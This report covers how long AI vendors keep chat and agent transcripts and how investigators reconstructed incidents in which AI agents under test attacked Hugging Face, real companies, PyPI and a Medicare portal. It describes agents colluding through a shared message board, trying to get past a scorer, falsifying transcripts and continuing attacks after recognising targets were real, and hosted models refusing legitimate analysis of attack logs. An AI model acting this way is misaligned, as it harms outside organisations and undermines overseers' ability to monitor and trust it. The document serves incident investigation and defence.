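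A missing record is harder to interpret. If the network log shows no upload, there may have been none, or the employee may have been working from home, outside the company's network. To find out which, the company can have an agent run a harmless script that contacts a test server, both from the office and from home, and check which logs record it.

Several products in Anthropic's catalogue offer to automate this matching. Bluebear Security's entry, for example, describes linking Claude activity to what coding agents ran on developers' machines, and Evoke Security's describes joining conversations with records from employees' computers. The entries don't give error rates, but a customer can run the same harmless script during a trial and check whether the product links the prompt, the command and the connection to the test server.

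## What is lost when transcripts expire or are never stored

Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a supplier last quarter's sales figures, and the agent attaches the company's full customer list. Nobody notices until 45 days later, when a customer complains that the supplier keeps phoning. The security team wants to know what the employee asked for, what the agent sent, and whether it had done this before. Much of the evidence may already be gone, depending on the product and the company's retention settings.

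| Record | How long it lasts | On day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT log files | 30 days | Gone, except for copies the company downloaded |
| The ChatGPT chat itself | Until the user deletes it, or a custom period of at least 90 days | In the employee's account, unless deleted |
| Claude chat | Until the user deletes it, or a custom period of at least 30 days | Available by default |
| Claude session on an employee's computer | Six years, or the company's custom period | Available by default |
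| The same, with HIPAA readiness (settings for US health-privacy rules) | 30 days | Gone |
| Claude session in the cloud | No default period | Available, unless something caused its deletion |
| Claude audit events | Six years | Available |
| Copilot audit record, standard licence | 180 days | Available, without the text |
| Copilot audit record, E5 licence | 180 days by default; 7 days to 1 year under a custom policy | Available by default, without the text |
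| Copilot audit record, E5 licence and ten-year add-on | Up to 10 years under a custom policy | Available by default, without the text |
| Purview record of another company's AI application | 180 days | Available if the company had turned on billing |

The retention periods for OpenAI and Anthropic come from documentation from May to November 2026. Microsoft's page on licences is undated, and the copy of its page on AI records is from February 2026.

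ChatGPT customers who relied on OpenAI to store the logs are in the worst position. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), last updated in May 2026, says chats stay in the user's account indefinitely by default. But the log files were the security team's documented way to retrieve messages, so the team may have to ask the employee to open the chat, even if the employee is a suspect. According to OpenAI's listing in Slack's app directory, OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. A chat that the employee deleted on day 10 would normally be gone by day 40. The app log, which could have held the data ChatGPT retrieved, is lost even if the chat survives.

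A Copilot customer can still find the audit record, which should list the files Copilot used. The text of the conversation is in the employee's mailbox and has its own retention rules. On day 45, the team can search back 180 days for earlier incidents, to 135 days before the agent sent the list.

Microsoft keeps Copilot records for 180 days unless the company sets a custom policy, even if the user has the more expensive E5 licence. By default, E5 extends retention to a year only for records from Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra (Microsoft's sign-in service). On day 200, a search for the customer list would return the E5 users who opened it in SharePoint but omit those who reached it only through Copilot, because Copilot's file access appears only in Copilot's own records. Retention depends on the licence of the employee who used Copilot, so buying one for the investigator doesn't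 help.

### When the retention period starts

Anthropic applies the retention period to each call an agent makes to the model, so the start of a transcript can expire before the end. Suppose the company has a 30-day period, and the employee kept one Claude Code session going from day 0 to day 20. On day 45, the messages from before day 15 are gone. The transcript begins with a placeholder labelled "retention_elapsed", and Anthropic moves the session's creation time forward to the oldest call it still has. An analyst who read only the list of sessions would see one created on day 15 and might conclude that the employee hadn't used the agent on day 0.

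According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, the retention period for an ordinary chat starts at its last observed activity. If the employee had used a chat over the same 20 days, the full transcript should still exist on day 45.

Lengthening the retention period after the company learns of the leak would not restore anything from local sessions, and doing so on day 20 would not have saved messages already captured. Anthropic stores each message for the period that applied when it captured the message. A message captured on day 0 under a 30-day period therefore expires on day 30, even if the company switches to six years on day 20. The only way to save it is to download it before it expires. Microsoft also fixes each audit record's lifetime when the record enters its system, so later changes to policies or licences apply only to new records.

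When a company shortens its retention period, Anthropic's API immediately stops returning local activity older than the new limit. The documentation implies that messages captured under the longer period remain in storage, so changing the setting back might make them visible again. Relying on this would be risky, because Anthropic warns in its lesson for administrators that shortening the period erases users' accumulated history and that deleted content does not come back.

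An investigator should therefore export everything relevant before analysing any of it. At Anthropic, the export should finish listing local sessions within 24 hours, because a slower run can skip sessions whose oldest activity is about to expire.

### A collector that was down for 40 days

A company that downloads its own copies can still lose some if its collector is down for too long. OpenAI has only the last 30 days of ChatGPT log files. If the collector fails on 1 March and is repaired on 10 April, it can recover files from about 11 March onward, but those from roughly 1 to 10 March are gone. Fivetran documents the same 30-day limit for its connector and attributes it to OpenAI's system.

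A repair by 30 March would have saved all the logs. After that, the company lost about one more day of logs for each day of delay, starting with the oldest.

The repaired collector may look healthy, because it requests everything since 1 March and receives a month of files. The team has to compare the earliest recovered record with the last one from before the failure, and should record the dates of the gap where future analysts will find them. If the agent sent the customer list on 5 March, the complaint would arrive on 19 April, after the repair. An analyst who didn't know about the outage would search a working archive, find no ChatGPT activity on 5 March, and might clear the employee.

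The company could still look for the missing days in employees' ChatGPT accounts and in the logs of connected services. A Claude Enterprise customer with the default six-year retention period would lose nothing in the same outage, unless someone deleted chats or cloud sessions in the meantime.

### Recording that was off and records that somebody deleted

A company can plan for transcripts to expire, but if it never turned on recording, there may be no transcripts at all. Enabling Anthropic's Compliance API a month late, or switching it off for a month, leaves a permanent one-month gap in audit events and local transcripts. Ordinary Claude chats don't depend on the API being on, so the company may be able to retrieve old ones after enabling it.

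When an employee deletes a chat, the effect depends on the product. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says chats follow the company's retention setting "unless a user deletes" them sooner. Deleting a conversation in Claude's add-in for Excel removes it only from the add-in, and the company can still retrieve the transcript until it expires. ChatGPT's published log files do not change, so a deleted chat's messages presumably remain in them for the rest of the 30 days. None of these deletions removes copies the company has already downloaded.

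When a chat is deleted, Anthropic also deletes any cloud session Claude started from it. Anthropic deletes Claude Tag transcripts when someone removes the channel from Claude Tag, deletes the channel in Slack, disconnects the Slack workspace or uninstalls the app from it. Disconnecting a misbehaving agent from Slack is an obvious way to stop it, but a team that did so before exporting the transcripts would destroy the best record of what the agent had done.

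The rules for cloud sessions also changed during 2026. According to an earlier version of its retention page, from before the November release of the Claude Fable 5.2 model, Anthropic kept these transcripts for six years unless a user deleted them sooner. It captured no local sessions for customers with HIPAA readiness, but now keeps those from Cowork and Claude Code for 30 days. A company that copied the old rules into its own policy would now be wrong on both points.

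### Four meanings of "not found"

An analyst might find the identifier of a local Claude session in an old alert and request the transcript on day 45. Anthropic replies "not found", which could be for any of four reasons. It probably gives the same reply for all four in part so that the holder of a key can't learn which sessions exist in organisations the key doesn't cover. The analyst can test each reason against other evidence.

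| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The key can't read the organisation that ran the session | Repeat the request with a key that covers every organisation under the same parent |
| The session never existed | Look for the identifier in earlier exports and confirm where the alert got it |
| Zero data retention applied to the session | Ask Anthropic whether and when it enabled this for the organisation |
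| Every message has expired | Compare the session's last activity with the retention settings then and now |

The reply does rule out a badly formed identifier and an encryption key that the customer has disabled, since each produces a different error. If the key is disabled, the transcript may be readable again once the key works, so the analyst shouldn't report it as deleted.

### What zero data retention covers

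Under zero data retention, the vendor does not store prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it mainly to companies that call their models directly, and both require approval. The shortest retention period a customer can set is 30 days in Claude Enterprise and 90 days in ChatGPT Enterprise.

Unless a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default in logs it uses to detect abuse. Its Responses API, one of the main ways to call its models, also stores responses for at least 30 days by default so that the customer's program can retrieve them. Zero data retention turns off both kinds of storage for eligible content, even if the program's request sets "store=true". An investigator who finds that setting in an agent's code therefore can't assume that OpenAI has the responses.

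The exceptions are extensive. This table gives the main ones as of autumn 2026.

| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Services that still store content | Saved conversations, hosted agents, uploaded files, batch jobs | Agents hosted by Anthropic, uploaded files, batch jobs, and the Team and Enterprise apps other than Claude Code |
| Content kept for safety or legal reasons | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Flagged inputs and outputs, for up to two years, and data the law requires it to keep |
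| Models outside the arrangement | Any model that OpenAI withdraws from it for a particular customer, with written notice | Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their later versions, unless Anthropic authorises it |

Both companies let customers with zero data retention use services that store content. A developer who uploads a customer list as a file may therefore leave a copy with the vendor without the security team knowing. This is a privacy failure, but the copy may help an investigator on day 45.

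Claude Code on the Enterprise plan has a separate arrangement, which Anthropic must enable for each organisation. According to Anthropic, it does not cover employees who sign in with personal accounts. If Anthropic's systems flag a covered session, Anthropic may keep the text for two years while the customer's own request for it returns "not found". The customer would have to ask Anthropic directly for the text, and might not get it.

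Zero data retention limits what the vendor stores, but customers can still keep their own logs for years. An agent's software can save each request before sending it and each response when it arrives. Companies using Claude Code may also have records in telemetry and in session files on employees' computers. Anthropic has a beta feature that exports telemetry to a service the customer chooses, and it is compatible with zero data retention for most direct model calls. The company has to set up its own logging before an incident, because the vendor will have no transcript to provide afterward.

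### Why the newest models require storage

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for its most capable models, including for customers who had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A system that checked each prompt and then discarded it would handle each failed attempt in isolation and keep no record connecting them.

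This is a good argument for storing some data, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right period. In the customer-list case, 30-day storage would have helped Anthropic's automated monitoring if it had flagged the session in time, but not a company that first heard of the problem on day 45. Storage by the vendor also doesn't give the customer access. A company that turns on 30-day retention for its own agent on the Claude Platform still can't retrieve the transcripts through the Compliance API.

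Both vendors have since offered options that keep the data in storage the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing "Private Safety Processing", which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Customers who combine it with zero data retention must provide that storage themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar option that keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that, in the interim, eligible customers can use zero data retention with the Fable models for their own internal applications.

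These systems might give investigators a record they lacked under zero data retention, depending on how long the customer keeps the data and whether its analysts can read it in a useful form. Anthropic's announcement mentions a "rolling window" of traffic but doesn't give its length, so a customer would need to ask how long it is before relying on it.

### The case for deleting sooner

Most conversations never matter to an investigation, and keeping them has drawbacks. The examples so far have all made longer retention look better because each began with an investigation that needed old records.

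Employees ask chatbots about illnesses, pay disputes and difficult managers. If use stays constant, a six-year archive contains about 73 times as much of this material as a 30-day one. An attacker who steals a key that can read the archive gets all of it. The other side in a lawsuit may get it all too, because they can demand whatever the company still has. A company that expects a lawsuit generally can't start deleting relevant records, so a short retention period has to be routine before then. Managers may also be tempted to use a security archive to find out how hard someone works or who has been looking for another job.

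A company can keep its records and control who reads them, but only deletion keeps them out of a lawsuit. Anthropic restricts access to the data it stores for its newest models. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and every access goes into a log they can't alter. A company could use the same rules for its own archive to make casual surveillance harder.

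Anthropic's customers mostly objected to who held the data. Banks and other regulated companies told Anthropic that adding a vendor with access to sensitive data meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts, and that strict rules governed who could read some of the material. Letting customers keep the data in storage they control addresses those objections, but it doesn't help employees who are mainly worried about their employer having it.

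Keeping only metadata, such as times, accounts and file names, is a more substantial compromise. In the customer-list case, metadata might show that the agent opened the list and then used a tool that sends email, but it would not show whether the employee had asked the agent to send the list. The company most needs to know that before it disciplines anyone.

A company can keep agents' transcripts longer than ordinary chats by using a separate archive. At Anthropic this takes some work, because the custom retention period for chats also applies to agents' sessions on employees' computers. Anthropic's lesson describes a fictional company, Pluto, that sets a short period for everyone because one regulated team needs it. A reviewer then copies whatever Pluto must keep longer into a separate archive. This is sensible if the reviewer copies only a few records, but copying everything would defeat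 the purpose of the short period.

I expect most companies could reasonably start by keeping full agent transcripts for a few months, with access limited to a few investigators. They could keep chats for less time and metadata for longer.

A thirty-day retention period is too short for agents that handle sensitive data. In this example, the company would have lost the evidence two weeks before realizing it needed it.

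### Laws that require longer records

Some companies can't choose a short retention period for every record. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, but an office chatbot is not high-risk just because it is a chatbot.

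These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once they apply, a company whose provider keeps logs for only 30 days will need its own copies. Article 12 of the Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It doesn't require a full transcript in every case, and metadata might be enough for some systems.

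US financial firms have older and longer duties. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers and dealers to keep communications relating to their business, including internal ones, for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Electronic storage systems must either prevent anyone from changing or erasing these records or keep an audit trail from which the firm can recreate the original. SEC Rule 204-2 generally requires investment advisers to keep, for five years, written communications about matters such as recommendations and advice.

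Neither rule mentions AI chats. Both clearly cover an email that an agent sends to a client about an investment, whoever drafted it. It is less clear whether they cover an employee's private chat with a chatbot while preparing such an email, since only one person took part. A firm that decides these chats aren't covered should get legal advice before letting them expire, because it can't recover them if a regulator disagrees.

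## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: reconstructing it from transcripts

Keeping transcripts doesn't help if nobody reads them in time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning text, but it didn't learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A security alert about other activity led to the discovery.

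### The attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a particular security flaw. An agent proves it got in by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data held in the target. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

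All the agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They began leaving messages for each other on it and found a way through it to the internet. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them on the server. From 11 to 13 July, agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of the production systems that process datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

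About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran without the usual filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software of its commercial products could reduce the tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems more than a hundredfold. This is some reassurance for customers, but OpenAI measured it itself, on a single test.

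### Who noticed what, and when

| Date | Event | Whose records showed it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace network scanning to ExploitGym agents that are using the package server as a message board, and let the test continue | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI staff find signs of an administrator-level break-in on the package server. OpenAI replaces the server and resumes testing on 7 July | OpenAI's monitoring and the server itself |
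| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July | Hugging Face's security telemetry |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it | Hugging Face's log of the attacker's actions |
| 19 July | OpenAI investigates unusual activity on its own systems, traces it to ExploitGym and begins stopping the tests | OpenAI's security monitoring |
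| 20 July | The two companies find that they are probably investigating the same incident | Both companies' records |

In late May, an OpenAI team had also seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signals and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. However, the staff who handled the alert on 27 June had identified the board.

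OpenAI now uses models to read agents' reasoning text and actions while the agents work. It says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since one agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. But OpenAI made the claim after the event, when it knew what behaviour to look for. Alerts also help only if they lead to the right decision, and one in June did not. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes of a page that it is a false alarm.

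Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the target's side. The company's detection system, which uses a model to sort security signals, flagged the break-in. Hugging Face then used other models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the log. It was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. A security team that plans to analyse logs with a hosted model should test the model on realistic attack data beforehand.

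An outside victim would normally have little beyond its own server logs, but Hugging Face also had the agent's logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them, according to a passage of its technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Even with this material, Hugging Face still didn't know on 16 July whose agents had attacked it.

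OpenAI linked its agents to the attack through files they had stored in somebody else's account on an outside service. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials in those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been replaced. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation was about activity that was not part of the attack, and without that alert Hugging Face might have had to discover the link itself.

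### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that it was working with two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on a review of the models' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

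The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was poor for judging how many agents took part, because it favoured the ones that did. After the investigators noted the gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlap and contain about 1,300 transcripts in total, all with reasoning text. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted them.

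The larger set corrected at least one misunderstanding. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent, but the investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents classified the material and picked out passages for people to check. This used about $400,000 of free model access from OpenAI, roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also had to lift its cybersecurity filters, which had caused the investigators the same kind of trouble that Hugging Face had run into.

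### What the review established

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

One agent found the credentials and later a way to make Hugging Face's server disclose data. Another reproduced that method and posted it, and hundreds then followed. Someone who read only one of the later transcripts might see an agent use a working credential without seeing where it came from. Wijk and colleagues could follow the attack from agent to agent because they had the board as well as the transcripts and could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

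The investigators also used the board to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. The agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of it. A company can run the same check on its own agents by picking random entries from an application's log and looking for the matching tool calls.

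Two reconstructions of an event can disagree even when it is well documented. OpenAI and Wijk's team place the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials at almost the same minute on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14 credentials and Wijk's team counts two. They may have been counting different things. Wijk's team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the team's remit.

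### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its report. Wijk's team concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so stolen answers would have been of little use to most of them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they wrote in their reasoning text that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show them how to get past the scorer.

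One of the main coordinating agents also hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents were supposed to break into. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

The downloads alone fit either explanation, since a private archive of test data could contain answers, clues about scoring, or both. To choose between them, an investigator needs some statement of what the agents were looking for. Messages on the board included part of this but were compressed and hard to follow, while the plans behind those messages were in the reasoning text.

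It also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, because they expected the results to help the group. A log of actions would look the same if the agents had misread their instructions. OpenAI would need to know which had happened, because clearer instructions might fix a misreading but wouldn't do much to stop agents that understood the limits and ignored them.

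The agents feared a scorer that didn't exist. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on a check of the transcripts, and an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag. The test's setup alone would therefore not have explained the agents' motive.

The finding is tentative. Reasoning text may leave out some of what drives a model's behaviour, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim. OpenAI had the same transcripts but wrote about stolen solutions, although it may have meant cheating in general. The investigators' explanation seems better because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the flags kept looking.

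### What the investigators couldn't see

OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July onwards, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. The review left out the agents' use of message boards during training since May and their break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems by 19 July. It also left out how the behaviour had developed in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate, so it doesn't cover why nobody stopped the agents, which a security team would probably ask first.

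Some evidence was already gone or incomplete. When OpenAI replaced the package server on 6 July, the new one started without the old messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the change. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, and they can't tell how those agents would have used what they had learned.

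The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Such estimates are good enough to show which stage of the attack came first, but less useful for matching one command to one line in Hugging Face's logs.

The automated classifications are even rougher. The share of agents that had shown an interest in altering their own transcripts was about 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under looser ones. The investigators also had to merge two categories of message in one chart because the model couldn't reliably tell them apart.

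The analysis agents also made plainer mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's deceptive code submission to Hugging Face without making the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. Controlled tests make it easier to measure how often automated reviewers are wrong, because the right answers are known.

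### OpenAI's right to edit the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning text. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. They were allowed to state publicly whether anything important was missing, and they wrote that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

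Critics objected that a report isn't independent if the company under investigation can redact it. OpenAI could also refuse access next time if it disliked the result. Some thought the dates and questions were far too narrow, and one argued that the investigators should have withdrawn if OpenAI wouldn't widen them. Another wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law forcing companies to cooperate after serious incidents.

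The investigators conceded part of this. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions on the questions they were asked. They took no payment other than the free model access, and they credit OpenAI with supplying more data each time they pointed out a gap.

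This concession is a good reason to distrust the report's tone, especially its praise for OpenAI's cooperation. It is a weaker reason to doubt the main counts, because the investigators would have had to knowingly publish false figures under their own names. A harder problem is that they could only vouch for what they saw. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board they used to check the transcripts.

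METR had asked for more access than this review had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data, read complete transcripts and interview staff. At OpenAI, the investigators got transcripts and interviewed nine researchers, but they couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. METR had also suggested that narrower first investigations could establish basic facts quickly, and this review is best read as one of them.

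### Can investigators trust the transcripts?

Wijk's team found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and every falsification they found was small in scale. Investigators should therefore check important entries against records that the agent couldn't change.

OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It says none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that the company's graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither report says whether they do. Until somebody explains the discrepancy between the reports, companies should assume that a capable agent with enough access could make its own transcript inaccurate.

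A transcript can make sense from beginning to end and still be forged. If it shows an agent running a command on a Hugging Face server, that server's own logs are a better test of whether this happened. The message board is a weaker check than it looks, because agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it before OpenAI made its copy on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out.

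The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning text, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. This makes the finding on motive somewhat more credible, but the same might not hold for future models if they learn that people use reasoning text as evidence.

When Claude works on employees' computers, the tool results are the part of the transcript that Anthropic can't verify, so a company investigating an agent with broad permissions should check them first.

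### What an enterprise customer would have had

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | A company investigating its own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Full text | None in the ChatGPT or Claude records described earlier |
| Choice of transcripts | OpenAI selected them | Any session that the product covers and the company has kept |
| Time of each action | Estimated afterwards | Approximate in Claude's transcripts, more exact in telemetry |
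| Logs from other systems | Only what OpenAI supplied | The company's own computer, network and application logs |
| Help with the analysis | Nine OpenAI researchers and about $400,000 of model use, with cybersecurity filters off | Whatever the company pays for, probably with filters on |

The customer is at a disadvantage mainly in working out why its agents acted as they did. With good machine logs, it could probably establish which systems they had entered and what they had copied. But without reasoning text, it would know about as much about their motives as Hugging Face did when it concluded that the agents were trying to get the solutions.

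If a company's agents left notes for each other, the notes might appear in tool calls and results. But a listing of a busy message board could easily exceed the default size limit in Claude's transcripts, and the analyst would then see only the top of the list.

Reading sessions one at a time is also a poor way to find coordination. An analyst might dismiss one odd message as a model's mistake, but probably not thousands in one place. Companies should therefore watch any service that several agents can write to, such as a package server, a shared folder or a ticket system. At OpenAI, the agents overloaded the package server, which went down on 4 July, a week before they broke into Hugging Face.

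## Unauthorised access by agents that was found weeks or months later

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI then searched the records of their earlier tests and training, and found that other agents had been breaking into real organisations' systems since at least April. Google's Gemini had done the same in May.

This table gives the dates for three cases. If a company has published only the month of the break-in, the table gives the delay as a range that allows for any day in that month.

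| | Claude, three organisations | OpenAI model, Medicare statistics portal | Gemini, three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From April | 19 June in Australia, 18 June in the US | May |
| Discovery | 24 July | By 12 August | By late July |
| Notice to the victim | 27 July | 10 September | Google gave no date |
| Public disclosure | 30 July | 24 September | 18 September |
| Break-in to discovery | 85–114 days for the earliest | Up to 54 days | Up to 91 days |
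| Discovery to notice | 3 days | At least 29 days | Unknown |
| Break-in to public disclosure | 91–120 days for the earliest | 97 days | 110–140 days |

### Claude: six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic found its incidents by searching stored transcripts for tests in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, which began on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and identified all three incidents on the second day. They involved six runs, about one in 23,500.

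The runs were hacking exercises in an environment provided by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The transcripts contained plenty of evidence of the unauthorised access. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, its reasoning text shows that it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop.

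In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

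Anyone who read one of these transcripts closely would probably have seen the problem, but at ten minutes each, one person would need about twelve working years to read all 141,006 transcripts. A simple alert for successful break-ins wouldn't have helped much, because these tests exist to measure whether Claude can break in. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, so they had no particular reason to look for attacks on real companies. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner.

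The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the activity. Anthropic doesn't say whether they had overlooked traces in their logs. By contrast, PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, without anyone seeing Claude's transcript. However, nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the removal led anyone to Claude, and Anthropic told PyPI about the incident after conducting its own search.

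Anthropic later reported a fourth hacking incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The article doesn't say whether the July search had covered that run and missed it.

### The Medicare portal: four weeks between discovery and notice

Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent had the task of researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble getting the figures, it broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

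Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages released in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI therefore had a usable record from June but began the review only after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it was better to share even partial information.

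OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia saw it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in.

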